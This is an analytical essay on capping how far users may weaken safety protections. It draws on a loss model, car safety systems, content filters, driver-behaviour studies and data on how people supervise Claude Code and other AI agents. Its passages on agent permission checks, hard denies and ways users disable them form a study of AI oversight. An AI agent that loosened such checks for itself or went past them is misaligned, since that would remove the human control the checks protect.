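Suppose a safety setting can be more or less lax. Let θ be the right laxity for a given user, counting harm to everyone. θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0, the strictest setting that is ever right, and 1, the laxest. Only the user knows θ, but the user prefers θ + b, where b is a bias towards weaker protection. The loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and θ, so a setting twice as far off is four times as bad.

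With free choice, every user picks θ + b and is off by b, so the loss is always b². (Some users go slightly above 1, which the product allows.) If everyone gets the same setting, the best one is 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, because a single setting ignores what users know about their own situation. Free choice is better than the fixed setting when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

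The third option is a cap on laxity, which is the same thing as a floor on protection. Users may choose any setting up to 1 − b. The resulting loss has two parts:

- Users whose θ is below 1 − 2b are unaffected and pick θ + b. They make up a share 1 − 2b of all users, and each loses b², so they contribute (1 − 2b) × b².
- The other users, a share of 2b, want more than the cap allows and end up at 1 − b. For some this is up to b too lax, and for others up to b too strict. The errors are spread evenly between these extremes, so the average squared error is b²/3, and these users contribute 2b × b²/3.

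The sum is

b² − 2b³ + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

for any b up to 1/2. The cap belongs at 1 − b because the users it stops then get the right setting on average. A higher cap would leave them too lax on average, and a lower one too strict.

| Bias b | Loss with free choice | Loss with a fixed setting | Loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
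| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

With a small bias of 0.1, the fixed setting is about eight times as bad as free choice, and the cap is 13% better than free choice. A designer could reasonably decide that this gain is too small to justify a cap. With a bias of 0.4, free choice is almost twice as bad as the fixed setting, while the cap is only 10% better than the fixed setting. At 0.5, the cap and the fixed setting perform the same because every user lowers protection as far as the cap allows.

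If all users have the same bias, b, the cap also never produces a worse result than free choice for any single user, judged by what is best overall. With free choice, every user ends up exactly b away from the right setting, while users stopped by the cap end up at most b away. But Ben has no bias, so the cap makes his result worse if the right setting for him is above it.

The calculation also extends to a mixed population. If a share p of users have the bias b, the rest have none, and the product has no way to distinguish them, the best cap is 1 − b√p. For a bias of 0.4, the cap is 0.6 if everyone is biased, 0.72 if half are and 0.87 if a tenth are. A small share of biased users therefore justifies only a loose limit. A maker who believes that most people turning protection down are biased will set a much stricter one, so the estimate of p matters as much as the theory.

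The model also assumes that users know θ, but Clara misjudges it, and other people may err in either direction or differently from day to day. Squared error treats a setting that is too strict as being as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount, so the cap should be lower than the formula suggests when a miss can kill.

In the model, users who hit the cap also stay there, but in reality some would disable the protection entirely. With a bias of 0.1, a fifth of users want less protection than the cap allows. With a bias of 0.4, four fifths do, so resistance is likely to be greatest where the model favors a strict limit. The model also assumes that whoever sets the limit wants what is best overall. Regulators and security departments are blamed for accidents but seldom for wasted time, so they may be biased toward too much protection, as Herley complained about security experts.

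### Floors in use

In the European Union, drivers may turn intelligent speed assistance off, but it must come back on the next time the car starts. The rule limits how long the weakest setting lasts, while still letting drivers turn the system off completely. This works well for a driver with a temporary reason to turn it off, such as a stretch of road where the car misreads the signs. It does little to stop someone who wants to speed every day and is willing to turn the system off on each trip.

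Other products fix the level of protection for certain categories, such as content that endangers children in Gemini's filters, and leave the rest adjustable. Gemini's adjustable levels don't account for severity, but the fixed categories partly make up for this because Google reserves them for what it calls core harms. In effect, Google has judged that no legitimate use of an app could outweigh the damage from these harms.

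AI Dungeon's Mature level places no limit on mature, violent or triggering material, but a filter for sexual content involving minors stays on at every level. When the filter detects such content, it stops the story and shows a message. Latitude acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, and a player who believes it has made one can press a button to continue. The company then receives an anonymous record of the passage to use in improving the filter. The button lets players continue after a false alarm, but it also lets them override the filter when it is right.

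Claude Code limits how far users can lower protection, and some limits are firmer than others. When automated review is on, the reviewing model can approve many risky actions if the user asks for them specifically. Anthropic designed it never to approve a group of actions called "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to an outside party. A user who insists on such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally. The hard denial therefore restricts the agent more than the user. It prevents a hasty "yes, go ahead" from exposing a company's secrets by requiring the user to take a separate, deliberate step.

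The mode that removes nearly all checks also has a limit. Claude Code still asks before the agent deletes the user's home directory or another critical location. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic does let users turn off this last prompt, with a variable whose name contains the words "even more dangerously". Users must set it before starting the program, since a line in a settings file has no effect. Because the deletion check can miss some commands, Anthropic recommends using this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the main computer.

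Some limits in Claude Code stop other people from lowering the user's protection. Software projects often include their own settings files, and a developer may download a project from a stranger. These files cannot start the agent with automated review or with the checks off, although they can select other modes. Users can also set limits on themselves. If a user tells the agent during a conversation not to publish anything, the instruction can get lost when the product shortens a long conversation to save space. A written "deny rule" is not lost this way, and it applies even with the other checks off.

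Employers' administrators can remove modes from the menu, choose the mode in which everyone's sessions start, and add hard denials, which block an action even when an employee asks for it. There is a good argument for giving employers this power. A leak of company data mostly harms the company and its customers, and an employee trying to finish a task may give that harm little weight. The company also pays for the hours its staff lose to unnecessary blocks, so it has more reason than an outside regulator to keep the limits tolerable.

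Limits on a shared research computer protect even more people. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and run large scientific computations for researchers. Users can turn off confirmation for routine commands, but the agent must always ask before it submits a computation. A submission can take up machines that other researchers are waiting for, and the computer's records attribute the job to the user, not to the agent.

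The agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. An unnoticed change to the agent's own configuration could loosen its permissions and so weaken the other limits. The designers describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but asks about the riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it never asks. The default is "approve", and they have not yet moved any kind of action to "autopilot" because they believe autonomy should follow evidence. In one case, an agent repaired a failed reconstruction of a black-hole image in less than an hour with the user's approval, so the prompts did not prevent useful work. Thareja and colleagues report no case in which a prompt stopped a harmful submission, but their few projects could hardly show how often that happens.

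Operating systems can set limits for every agent at once. In *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents*, Pandey (2026) reported in October that Apple plans stricter controls on Full Disk Access, which lets a Mac app read nearly all of a user's data. An agent with this permission can access private files, messages and browsing history. The messages include what friends and colleagues wrote in confidence, so a user who grants the permission is also deciding for them.

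### Weaker protection after a check

A floor can differ from person to person if the product has a way to distinguish them. The braking rule makes an exception for police vehicles, for example. It is easy to verify that a law enforcement agency owns a vehicle, and police have unusual reasons to drive close to other cars.

American law has a similar arrangement for air bags. In the 1990s, air bags killed some children and small adults in crashes they could otherwise have survived, so some people were safer without one. Owners who belong to a risk group, or who carry someone who does, can apply to NHTSA for permission to have an on-off switch installed. The eCFR rule requires a dealer or repair business to install the switch, and only a key or similar object can operate it. Unlike emergency braking, the air bag stays off until someone turns it back on. An automatic reset would be dangerous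 because a parent who forgot to switch the air bag off again could put an infant at risk. The procedure relies on the applicant's honesty, but an official form and a trip to the garage will deter most people who merely dislike air bags.

Online services mostly check age. When British rules on age checks took effect in July 2025, the chat service Discord began requiring users in the country to prove that they were adults, with a face scan or an identity document, before they could loosen its filter or see images the filter had blurred. Unlike AI Dungeon's confirmation, this check is a real barrier for a child, but it creates a new risk for adults. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into an outside support provider that handled appeals over age checks, and that they might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from those appeals.

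Such checks work when the limit depends on a verifiable fact, such as a user's age or who owns a car. They are of little use when the concern is disregard for others, because no document reveals it. A face scan can show that someone asking for a looser image filter is 35, but not what they intend to do with a photograph of a colleague.

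## Who turns protection down

A floor is easier to justify if the people who turn protection down are mostly like Clara rather than Ben. Researchers cannot see people's reasons directly, but they can compare how much danger people get into when they turn protection down and when they leave it on. If those who turn it down get into more danger, the protection goes mostly to people who need it less, and it prevents less harm than its designers expected. The opposite can also happen, with people who have more to fear asking for more protection.

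### Seat belts

In 1985, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans described a problem he called "selective recruitment": the drivers who would gain most from a seat belt wore one least often. As Jamson (2006) recounts in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, Evans used American crash statistics to show that the more severe a crash was, the less likely the driver was to have been wearing a belt. Jamson also cites American studies from the 1980s in which women and older drivers wore belts most.

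Severity here has to mean the force of the crash. If it meant the driver's injuries, the same pattern would appear even if everyone drove alike, because belts prevent injuries. Selective recruitment also distorts simple comparisons of death rates between people who wear belts and people who don't. If those without belts crash harder, some of their extra deaths come from how they drive, so the comparison overstates how much belts help.

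### Nearly two thousand cars

Crash records cover only people who crashed. For ordinary driving, the best evidence comes from *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016), a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors that followed 1,958 cars for about a year and 18.8 million miles. Volunteers drove their own Chevrolets and Cadillacs as usual while the cars sent data over General Motors' in-car communications service.

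Each car had two warning systems, neither of which could brake or steer. The collision system showed an amber icon when the driver followed another car much too closely. If a crash looked imminent, it flashed a red light and either beeped or vibrated the seat. Drivers could set it to Far, Medium, Near or Off, and Far, the earliest warning, was the default. The lane system warned drivers who crossed a lane marking without signalling. It could only be on or off, and was on by default. Both systems kept their settings until the driver changed them.

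The cars kept logging alerts when a system was off, so Flannagan and colleagues could count how often each driver would have triggered a warning. With the collision system off, the cars logged alerts at the Far threshold. Those counts can be compared fairly only with counts from the Far setting, because Near and Medium produce fewer alerts regardless of who is driving.

| Type of alert | Median per 100 miles, system on | Median per 100 miles, system off | Difference |
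|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure | 37.4 | 48.4 | 29% |
| Following too closely | 8.1 | 9.6 | 18% |
| Imminent collision | 1.1 | 1.3 | 19% |

For the two collision alerts, "on" means the Far setting. The percentages are calculated from unrounded rates. On all three measures, driving with the warnings off involved more of the situations the warnings are meant for.

Drivers turned the lane warning off for half of all driving time and the collision warning off for only 9%. They kept the collision warning on Far for 59% of the time, on Medium for 17% and on Near for 15%, so when they reduced it, they usually chose a later warning rather than turning it off. The lane warning had no middle setting. It was also much more of a nuisance, since drivers triggered it more than 30 times as often as the imminent-collision alert.

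Drivers took months to settle on their settings, so a survey of new owners in their first month would have given the wrong picture of how they used both the lane and collision warnings. In the Chevrolet Equinox, the share of trips with the lane warning off rose from 38% to 78% over the first 10,850 miles and then levelled out. The share rose from 20% to 38% in one Cadillac model and from 32% to 40% in the other. Drivers tended to switch the collision warning from Far to other settings, then drift back to Far after about 12,000 miles.

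Older drivers kept more protection. Each extra decade of age lowered the odds of choosing Off over Far by about 20%. Drivers whose monthly mileage was one standard deviation above average had 42% higher odds of having the lane warning off, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 59%. Mileage alone is no reason for a weaker setting, because driving twice as far brings twice as many false alarms but also twice as many real dangers. High-mileage drivers may turn the warning off because their irritation grows faster than the number of warnings.

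Drivers' choices also varied with their driving style, though less consistently. Equinox drivers who followed other cars more closely than average were more likely to choose Medium over Far. Those who spent more time over the right-hand lane marking were more likely to turn the lane warning off, as selective recruitment would predict. But in Flannagan and colleagues' month-by-month analysis of lane-keeping, Equinox drivers with the warning off spent less time over that marking than those with it on.

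The largest difference was between types of alert. Cadillac owners could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and they used the seat about 90% of the time. The lane warning was off 38% of the time with the seat, compared with 71% in the Equinox, which could only beep. The corresponding figures for the collision warning are 6% and 17% in the study's summary, but 2.5% and 16% in a table that groups the drivers slightly differently. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the seat makes drivers more willing to keep the warnings on.

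That is plausible, but the comparison is mostly between Cadillac buyers and Chevrolet buyers, and the seats were not randomly assigned. Four of the ten authors worked for General Motors, which sells the seat. Still, if even half of the gap is due to the seat, many drivers who look careless in the Equinox data just dislike beeping.

### Why the alert rates differ

Self-selection is the obvious explanation for the higher alert rates. People who tailgate and drift across lanes hear more warnings, resent them and turn them off. If so, they would have had more alerts than other drivers from the day they bought the car.

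But the warnings may also have changed how people drove if they kept them on. A driver who sees the amber icon and drops back is less likely to get an imminent-collision alert a minute later, and after a few months may keep a longer distance out of habit. A driver who turned the system off in the first week would get neither benefit. Two people who started out driving the same way would then have different alert rates, even though recklessness had nothing to do with the choice to turn the system off.

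Roads may also affect who turns the lane warning off. Each additional lane alert on a trip was associated with 4% higher odds that the warning was off for that trip. Narrow or winding roads set off the warning for any driver, and people who use them every day have a good reason to silence it. Equinox drivers who did more of their driving at 35–55 mph were more likely to have the warning off. This is still self-selection, but based on annoyance rather than danger, and it would describe Ben better than Clara.

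The gap should exist from the start if self-selection causes it, and grow gradually if the missing warnings do. Flannagan and colleagues' results fit both patterns. In the Equinox, the rate of imminent-collision alerts was higher with the system off at almost every mileage. In the Cadillacs, the rates on the Off and Far settings were similar at first, and the Off rate became higher only after about 10,000 miles. Alerts became rarer as drivers gained experience, but only about two thirds as fast with the system off. But drivers with the lane warning off already spent more time over the left-hand marking when their cars were nearly new, which points to self-selection.

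Even these clues are uncertain because the groups kept changing. As more Equinox owners turned off the lane warning, the "off" group at 10,000 miles no longer had the same drivers as at 1,000. A cleaner test would turn the warnings off for a random half of drivers, or compare each driver's alert rate just before and after switching them off.

Alerts are also only a rough measure of crash risk. In nearly half of the imminent-collision alerts, the car ahead was no longer in the way four seconds later, usually without much effort by the driver. The car ahead was still there and slowing down in only about 19% of them. A driver with 19% more alerts may therefore have much more or much less than 19% more crash risk. More than half of the cars in the sample belonged mainly to drivers aged 60 to 79, and only 7% to drivers under 40. If driving styles vary more among younger drivers, selection could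 be stronger in the whole population than in this study.

### Drivers who could switch off a speed limiter

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) allows a more direct test, because researchers can first measure how much a driver speeds and then see whether that driver uses the system. Jamson did this with 18 people, ten in a driving simulator and eight on a 70 km route on real roads. Everyone first drove without ISA. On later drives, ISA stopped the car from exceeding the speed limit, but drivers could turn it off and on with buttons on the steering wheel.

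The drivers kept ISA on roughly half the time. On real roads it was on about 60% of the time, except where the limit dropped from 96 to 48 km/h at a rural settlement and use fell to around 30%. Drivers said they felt pressed by the traffic behind them. They did not always speed when ISA was off. On most of the route, they had it off about 40% of the time but exceeded the limit only about 10% of the time.

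Jamson concludes, on thin evidence, that the drivers who would benefit most from ISA are the ones who choose not to use it. On the road, the correlation between speeding on the first drive and later use of ISA was −0.43, so drivers who sped more tended to use it less. In the simulator, the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. Jamson marks the −0.43 as statistically significant, but with eight independent observations, a rank correlation normally has to reach at least 0.64 to be significant even by a lenient test. Jamson also writes in the abstract that drivers who admitted enjoying speeding used ISA less, but the correlation between drivers' questionnaire answers and their use of the system was only −0.20.

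Larger British trials give better evidence. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, lent ISA cars to drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire for six months each and analysed data from 79 of the drivers. ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last. According to Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, drivers could override the limiter by pressing a red button or flooring the accelerator. The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the speed limit or entered a zone with a different limit.

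Before the trial, a questionnaire divided the drivers into those who intended to speed ("intenders") and those who did not. The table gives the share of distance that each group drove with ISA overridden.

| Drivers | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| 40 and over | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Intenders | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Non-intenders | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% |
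| Fleet drivers | 5.5% | 19.6% |

Men also overrode ISA more than women. On 30 mph roads, for example, men overrode it for 9.3% of the distance they drove, compared with 6.6% for women. Lai and colleagues see a general tendency for the drivers who need ISA most to use it least. The figures for age and sex support this, as do those for intenders on 70 mph roads, which are mostly motorways.

On 30 mph roads, however, where drivers are likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists, intenders and non-intenders behaved almost identically, and the small difference is the opposite of what selective recruitment would predict. Lai and colleagues infer that intenders overrode the system selectively rather than driving aggressively everywhere. If so, many of them were less like David, who disregards other people, than like someone who thinks that 80 mph on an empty motorway is harmless. The contrast between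 roads was even sharper among the fleet drivers, who used the cars for work. They overrode ISA about half as often as private motorists in 30 mph zones but considerably more often on 70 mph roads. Drivers' willingness to accept protection thus depended heavily on the road, so a single label such as "risky driver" does not describe them well.

The questionnaire was also a rough guide to who needed ISA, because stated intentions explained only 11% of the variation in how much people sped. Some "non-intenders" probably sped a lot, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

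Drivers who often override protection can still benefit from it. Younger drivers overrode ISA most, yet it appears to have reduced their speeding more than that of older drivers. They had more speeding to reduce, and each override ended automatically. If the cars had used a switch that stayed off, as the General Motors systems did, the same drivers might have lost the protection altogether. However, drivers overrode ISA more often as they gained experience, and Lai and colleagues could not identify a point at which overriding levelled off.

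Neither the British nor the American volunteers represent all drivers. People who answer a newspaper advert for a car with a speed limiter are presumably more open to one than the average motorist, and many of the Americans whom Reagan and Cicchino surveyed would not keep even a speed warning on. The drivers most hostile to ISA probably never applied, so the trials may understate selection. Carsten and colleagues report that 56% of participants approved of making ISA compulsory for all drivers. One possible reason is that drivers who keep to the limit when others don't have impatient drivers behind them, which would not happen if everyone had to use the system.

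### What selection costs

A simple calculation shows how much self-selection matters. Suppose protection reduces the risk of everyone who uses it by a proportion e, and let w be the share of all risk, before any protection, that belongs to the people who switch it off. Then

fall in total risk = e × (1 − w)

If people switch off at random, w equals their share of the population. If riskier people switch off more, w is larger.

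Suppose that 30% of drivers carry twice the risk of the rest and that protection cuts each driver's risk by 40%. If the other drivers each have a risk of 1, the total per 100 drivers without protection is 30 × 2 + 70 × 1 = 130. Protection lowers that total by 40% if nobody switches it off, and by 0.4 × 0.78 = 31.2% if 22% of drivers switch it off at random.

If half of the risky drivers and a tenth of the rest switch the protection off, that is still 15 + 7 = 22 drivers, but they carry 15 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 37 of the 130 units of risk, or 28.5%. The protection then covers 71.5% of the risk, so total risk falls by only 0.4 × 71.5% = 28.6%. The table also shows the two extreme cases.

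| Who the 22% are | Their share of all risk | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary drivers | 16.9% | 33.2% |
| A random mix | 22.0% | 31.2% |
| Half of the risky, a tenth of the rest | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| Only risky drivers | 33.8% | 26.5% |

In the third row, switching off reduces protection by 11.4 percentage points. The loss would be 8.8 points even if people switched off at random, so only 2.6 points come from higher-risk people being more likely to switch off. The loss would be smaller with a risk gap like the one in the General Motors study. If the 22% who switch off have 19% more risk than those who keep the protection, total risk falls by 29.9%.

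A designer may therefore reduce risk more by making protection tolerable to everyone than by finding the few reckless users. If a less irritating alarm halved the number of people who switch it off, without changing the mix of people who do so, total risk would fall by 34.3%, compared with 31.2% from removing selection entirely while 22% still switch off. About half as many drivers switched off the lane warning when it used a vibrating seat, although it is unclear how much of that difference the seat caused.

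The result depends on the assumption that protection helps everyone in the same proportion, but a speed limiter does almost nothing for a driver who never speeds. If protection cuts the risk of risky drivers by 40% and does nothing for the others, total risk falls by 14.4% when 22% of drivers switch it off at random, but by only 9.2% when half of the risky drivers switch it off. Selection then removes more than a third of the benefit. However, if risky drivers would ignore warnings anyway, little is lost when they turn them off. The calculation counts all risk equally, whoever bears it, so it cannot show how much of the loss falls on pedestrians.

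### When people at high risk want more protection

Who adopts a protection matters much more when a few people carry most of the risk, as they often do in computer security. Criminals who steal passwords will take almost anyone's, but a government that wants to read a journalist's messages targets that journalist. If 1% of users each face 100 times the risk of any other user, they carry about half of the total risk. If only these users adopt a protection that cuts their risk by 40%, total risk falls by about 20%. If a random 1% adopt it instead, total risk falls by 0.4% on average.

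Some technology companies offer extra protection for people at high risk of being targeted. Google launched its Advanced Protection Program in 2017 for people such as journalists, activists and political campaign staff. It requires a passkey or physical security key to sign in on a new device and limits which other apps can access the account. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for the very few people who might be targeted with sophisticated spyware. It blocks most types of message attachments and makes some websites work badly.

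These drawbacks probably deter mostly people who don't need the protection. Someone with no enemies has little reason to put up with Lockdown Mode, while a dissident may find it worth the drawbacks. Ordinary users who turn it down are choosing sensibly, much as Herley argued about security advice in general. But this is inferred from how the products work and whom they are for, not from data on who uses them.

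Many people at high risk also appear not to protect themselves until prompted. Facebook Protect is a programme for accounts that attackers are likely to target, including those of human rights defenders, journalists and officials. In December 2021 Facebook said that more than 1.5 million accounts had enabled it, and that nearly 950,000 of these had newly turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. So well over half had lacked this basic protection until Facebook approached them. High risk may make people more willing to accept protection, but they first have to know about the risk and the protection.

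Drivers who like speed are more dangerous and also find speed limiters more annoying, so riskier drivers are less likely to want one. A journalist's risk comes from other people's hostility, which doesn't make a security key any less convenient. Journalists also suffer much of the harm themselves, whereas speeding drivers also endanger everyone nearby.

Users of AI agents could fall into either pattern. A programmer who turns off all checks may be impatient and careless with other people's data. Another may have followed Anthropic's advice and confined the agent to an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, so the weak setting goes with low risk. The share of sessions that run without checks, which Anthropic reported as a quarter, does not distinguish between these two kinds of user. To find out which pattern holds, a company would have to compare what agents can reach, and how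 often they attempt something harmful, in sessions with and without the checks.

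## Whether people who lower protection judge the risk well

Choosing a weaker setting is sensible only if the user's confidence matches their competence, as Ben's does. Three mistakes can lead people to a setting that is too weak. They may overrate their skill, and so underestimate how much harm a warning would prevent. They may also underrate the danger, as Clara does, or overrate what the weaker setting gains them, such as the time it saves. The effects of these mistakes multiply. If Anna made all three by a factor of two, she would choose a threshold of about 0.8% instead of 0.1%.

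The remedies differ too. Accident statistics may help people who underrate the danger. But Benoît and Dubra note in *Overconfidence?* (2007) that people who overrate their driving will not take enough care just because they hear about general risks. These drivers presumably assume that the statistics describe other people.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

In the best-known study of how drivers rate themselves, published in 1981, the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to compare either their skill or their safety with that of the other participants. Among the Americans, 93% thought they were more skilful than the median driver, and 88% thought they were safer. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%.

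Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, which had no middle category for people who felt average, 93% placed themselves above the median for safety and 91% for skill. When other participants could choose "average", 91% still rated themselves above it for safety, but only 78% for skill.

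Since only half of all drivers can be above the median, psychologists have usually treated such figures as proof of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra disagree. In their example, a third of drivers are bad and have an 80% chance of causing an accident in a given period. Another third are middling, with a 40% chance, and the rest never cause one. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are. After one period, 60% of drivers have a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that one of them is a good driver is

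(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

Their average chance of causing an accident in the next period is 2/9, or 22%, compared with 40% for drivers as a whole. So 60% of drivers conclude, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably better than average. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), the published version of this argument, concludes that people rating themselves better than average cannot alone show overconfidence.

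More detailed answers can show that some drivers overrate themselves. In Benoît and Dubra's model, people's beliefs are right on average, so the chances that 100 drivers give themselves of being among the best 30 must add up to 30. Suppose that drivers place themselves in the top 30% only if they think they have at least an even chance of belonging there. Then at most 60 drivers can do this, because 60 × 0.5 = 30. If 70 do, their chances add up to at least 35, and some of them must be overrating themselves. Koppel and colleagues' data allow this test.

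| Share who placed themselves in the top 30% | Safety | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Scale like Svenson's | 71% | 61% |
| Scale with an "average" option | 69% | 52% |
| Highest share without overconfidence | 60% | 60% |

The safety ratings are clearly above the limit, but the skill ratings are not, so these drivers may have judged their skill reasonably. Svenson's American respondents rated their safety even higher, with half placing themselves in the safest 20%, where the limit is 40%, though only about 40 people answered that question. Overconfidence is only one possible explanation. People who take online surveys may be safer drivers than their neighbours. People may also disagree about what safe driving is, so someone who never speeds and someone who always keeps up with the traffic can both sincerely put themselves near the top.

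Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) ran two experiments designed to meet this kind of criticism. On easy quizzes, participants still ranked themselves higher than a rational population that cared only about money would. But on difficult tasks, most people commonly rank themselves below average. If safety settings follow the same pattern, people will be most tempted to lower protection when the task feels easy, as everyday driving does to most drivers.

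None of these studies recorded safety settings, so they cannot show that overconfidence leads people to lower protection. A belief that nine in ten drivers share also cannot explain much of why some turn a warning off and others keep it on. The drivers in the General Motors study mostly kept the collision warning on, whatever they thought of their own ability.

### Computer experts and malware

Computer experts seem more justified than most people in going without protection. For *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (2013), Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues sold 50 identical laptops with antivirus software to people recruited around a Montreal university. They monitored the laptops for four months and examined them every month. Participants counted as experts if they said they had set up a home network, created a web page and installed an operating system.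 Because these criteria measure what people have done rather than how skilled they think they are, the study can test whether experts are safer but not whether they overrate themselves.

Antivirus software caught at least one piece of malware (malicious software) for about 7 of the 9 experts, compared with 16 of the other 41 participants. But experts did not have significantly more detections overall.

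With so few people, this result is fragile. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. But the test statistic printed beside it normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.58, so one number is probably a misprint. They also give the number of affected users as 19 in one place and 23 in another, and they call expertise a weak risk factor.

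Larger studies have had similar results. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues (2018) describe research at a multinational company where people with technical expertise were more likely to encounter malware. Ovelgönne and colleagues (2017) analysed eight months of data from 1.6 million computers running Symantec's security software and found that software developers were more at risk than other groups of users.

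Experts may encounter more malware because they do more with their computers. In the Montreal study, people who installed more programs or visited more websites were also more likely to encounter malware, and the researchers analysed expertise and activity separately. If an expert installs three times as many programs as other people, and each is half as likely to be malicious, the expert is 1.5 times as exposed despite choosing programs more carefully.

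But careful choices do not make antivirus software unnecessary. To do without it, an expert would have to catch what it catches, and the malware it detected had already reached the laptop, however much its owner knew about computers. The software stopped this malware, so the detections are not losses. Everyone in the study had protection, so the study cannot show how experts would have fared without it.

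Within four months, 38% of participants had encountered malware, far more than the researchers had expected. The researchers had based their expectations largely on their own experience, such as how often their antivirus software gave a warning. If security researchers misjudge a common danger this way, ordinary users are unlikely to do better from experience alone.

### What people think they gain

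People who turn protection off often want to save time, but they can be wrong about how much they save. For example, a driver who switches off a speed limiter to drive at 80 mph instead of 70 saves just over a minute every 10 miles.

A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers can misjudge even whether AI saves them time. In 2025, METR had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

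AI has improved a great deal since then, and the slowdown finding is out of date. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the true speed-up was larger.

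The first trial did not test safety settings, but the mistaken beliefs it found are still relevant to them. A programmer who switches an AI agent to auto-approve notices the missing prompts at once, but time spent repairing an unwanted change may feel like ordinary work. If auto-approve removes 30 ten-second prompts each working day, it saves the programmer 5 minutes. If it also lets through one bad change a month that takes two hours to repair, repairs take an average of about 6 minutes per working day. The programmer loses time overall but feels faster on almost every day. Auto-approve may well save time in practice, because prompts can also leave the agent waiting while its user is away from the desk. To find out, users would have to record the time they spend on repairs as well as the time they save.

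### Experience with AI agents

If people learn to judge an AI agent by using it, experienced users should choose better settings than beginners. The best data on how users' choices change with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before automated review became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

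People may be using auto-approve more because they have become complacent and stopped checking after nothing bad happened. Anthropic thinks experienced users have instead changed how they supervise. Someone who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The interruptions are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention.

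However, people mostly interrupted for reasons that have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. People who watch for poor work may also notice dangerous actions, but they have to notice in time to stop them. An approval prompt appears before the agent deletes a folder, whereas an interruption a few seconds after the deletion may be useless.

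The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of vigilance. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign too. It may be right both times, because users may intervene less when the agent improves and more when they become more alert, so neither a fall nor a rise proves that people are supervising well.

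The experienced users were also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its results in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have liked auto-approve from the start, and people whose agent ruined a project may have quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that new users began with manual approval by default, so part of the increase in auto-approval may come from people changing the setting to suit themselves. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which require more interruptions.

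Both explanations therefore remain possible, and they may apply to different people. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument is reasonable if approval prompts do little good, but Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down, and it did not compare the harm done with and without auto-approve.

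*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when an agent asks for too much data. The study analysed the answers of 203 Americans who imagined training a personal assistant. In 20 questions, they decided whether the assistant could share their data always, just this once, not this time or never. Five of the questions included data that the task did not require.

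Participants were more cautious about the faulty requests. On those, 25.6% never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the correct ones. There were fewer faulty requests, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share", which may partly explain the difference. But having fewer requests should also have lowered the percentage of people who chose "never share" at least once, and that percentage was higher for the faulty requests (79%) than for the correct ones (68%). Many participants evidently spotted unnecessary requests.

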